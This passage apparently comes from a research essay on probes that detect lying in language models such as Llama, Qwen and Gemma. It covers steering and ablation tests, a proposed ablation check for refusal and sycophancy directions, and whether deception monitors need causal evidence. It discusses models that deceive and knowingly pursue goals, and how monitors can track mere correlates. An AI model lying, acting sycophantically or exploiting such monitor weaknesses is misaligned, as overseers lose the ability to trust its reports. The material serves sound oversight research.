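| Medieval physician | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| Flat-earther | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.998 |
| Wizard from the Harry Potter books | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.979 |

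The wizard stands out in Gemma 3 even after allowing for that model's lower average. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about such fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real one. If the entanglement is stronger in Gemma 3, the gap may reflect what the model believes while in character, and the probe may be working properly. The researchers checked each model's beliefs only when it was answering as an assistant, so the results don't show whether this explanation is right.

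Questions on which the models' beliefs differ make an even sharper test, although experimenters usually discard them. Suppose Llama and Qwen both state that a certain river flows north, when Qwen believes this but Llama correctly believes it is false. The statement is then a lie from Llama but a mistake from Qwen, so good lie probes should give it a high score in Llama and a low score in Qwen. If both scores are high, the probes are probably responding to the falsehood or to the text itself. A test based on a simple correlation between the two models' scores would have treated that result as a success.

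### Pushing along a direction and removing it

The tests so far show what the scores respond to. A further question is whether the models use the directions that the probes found.

Steering can partly test whether two probes track the same concept. If steering along each model's deception direction makes both models lie more, that is some evidence that the directions play the same role. But the test needs a comparison with steering in random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on questions where their wrong answers were unstable. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points respectively, so a small part of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction.

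The result can also depend on how experimenters measure success. Bajwa and Poesio distinguish changing how a model perceives a text from making it produce the behaviour, and find that the two measures can give contradictory results. Experimenters who used one measure in Llama and the other in Qwen could therefore find a difference between the models that isn't there.

Even a successful push doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. For that, one can remove the direction from the hidden state and see whether the behaviour stops:

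h → h − (w · h)w

where w has length 1. Return to the hidden state with two numbers, where the first rises with deception and the second with how elaborate the reply is. Suppose later layers use only the first number when the model lies. The mean difference in the role-play data was (1, 2), which becomes (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. Adding five units of it raises the deception number by about 2.2, so the model lies more. But removing it from the state (1, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.4). The deception number has lost only a fifth of its value, and the model will probably go on lying. The direction passes the steering test because it contains some deception, and fails the removal test because it consists mostly of something else.

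An independent experimenter has proposed removing a safety probe's direction as a standard check of whether the behaviour depends on it, and tried this on refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Every direction could steer the models, but removal had less reliable effects. In Gemma 2, removing the mean-difference direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. In Llama 3, removing the mean-difference direction for sycophancy reduced the behaviour, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect.

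The proposed check goes like this:

1. Compute the mean difference between the two classes.

2. Find the direction along which examples vary most *within* each class, remove it from the hidden states and compute the mean difference again.

3. If the two mean differences have a cosine of at least 0.80, use the original one. Otherwise use the corrected one, because the original probably contains a large confound.

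4. Remove the chosen direction at every token and measure how often the behaviour occurs. If the change could be chance or goes the wrong way, raise an alarm.

In Gemma 2, the cosine was 0.54, and removing the corrected direction cut refusals by 17 points. The check found a causal direction in 17 of 22 cases and flagged the other 5, where no direction the experimenter tried had the expected effect.

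This perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenter chose the cut-off of 0.80 after seeing that the cosines fell into two groups, one at or below 0.55 and the other at or above 0.92. Cosines for new models may well fall in between. Removal tests also have limits. If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use that direction, since later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed. If the behavior does change, the cause could be general damage to the model, so removal needs a random direction as a control, just as steering does.

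Nobody seems to have compared the effects of removing the deception direction across several model families. A good comparison would measure other behaviors, such as fiction writing, as well as lying. If removing the direction mainly reduces lying in Llama but mainly reduces fiction writing in Qwen, the two directions serve different functions, regardless of the probes' AUROCs.

### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

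Many people who build monitors would say that a probe's direction doesn't have to cause deception to be useful for detecting it, just as a thermometer can measure a fever without causing it. Gupta and colleagues accept that failed steering doesn't show that a probe is useless for detection, although it weakens claims about mechanism. They ask that the evidence match the claim. Observing a behaviour can be enough to justify monitoring it, but a safety case that must hold up in new conditions needs evidence about causes.

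Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one auditing tool among several. Such a detector may be useful even if it tracks only a correlate of lying, such as general misbehaviour, because the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. The strong hope is that a detector will support statements such as "there is a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently, which would make evidence about beliefs especially valuable.

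A correlate of deception may hold in one model and fail badly in another, as the obedience results show. A direction that a model needs in order to lie should be a safer basis for an alarm, because the model couldn't easily keep lying without it. But this is only likely, and removal experiments cover only the situations tested.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing two causal claims. Borsboom and colleagues require that deception cause the probe's score. Pushing activations along the probe's direction, or removing that direction, tests the reverse, that the direction causes deception. A probe could meet only the first requirement, for instance by detecting a trace that lying leaves in the hidden state and that no later layer uses. Such a trace is enough for an alarm if it appears in both models whenever they lie, but it isn't enough to show that Llama and Qwen use the same internal state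 to deceive, because that is a claim about what the state does.
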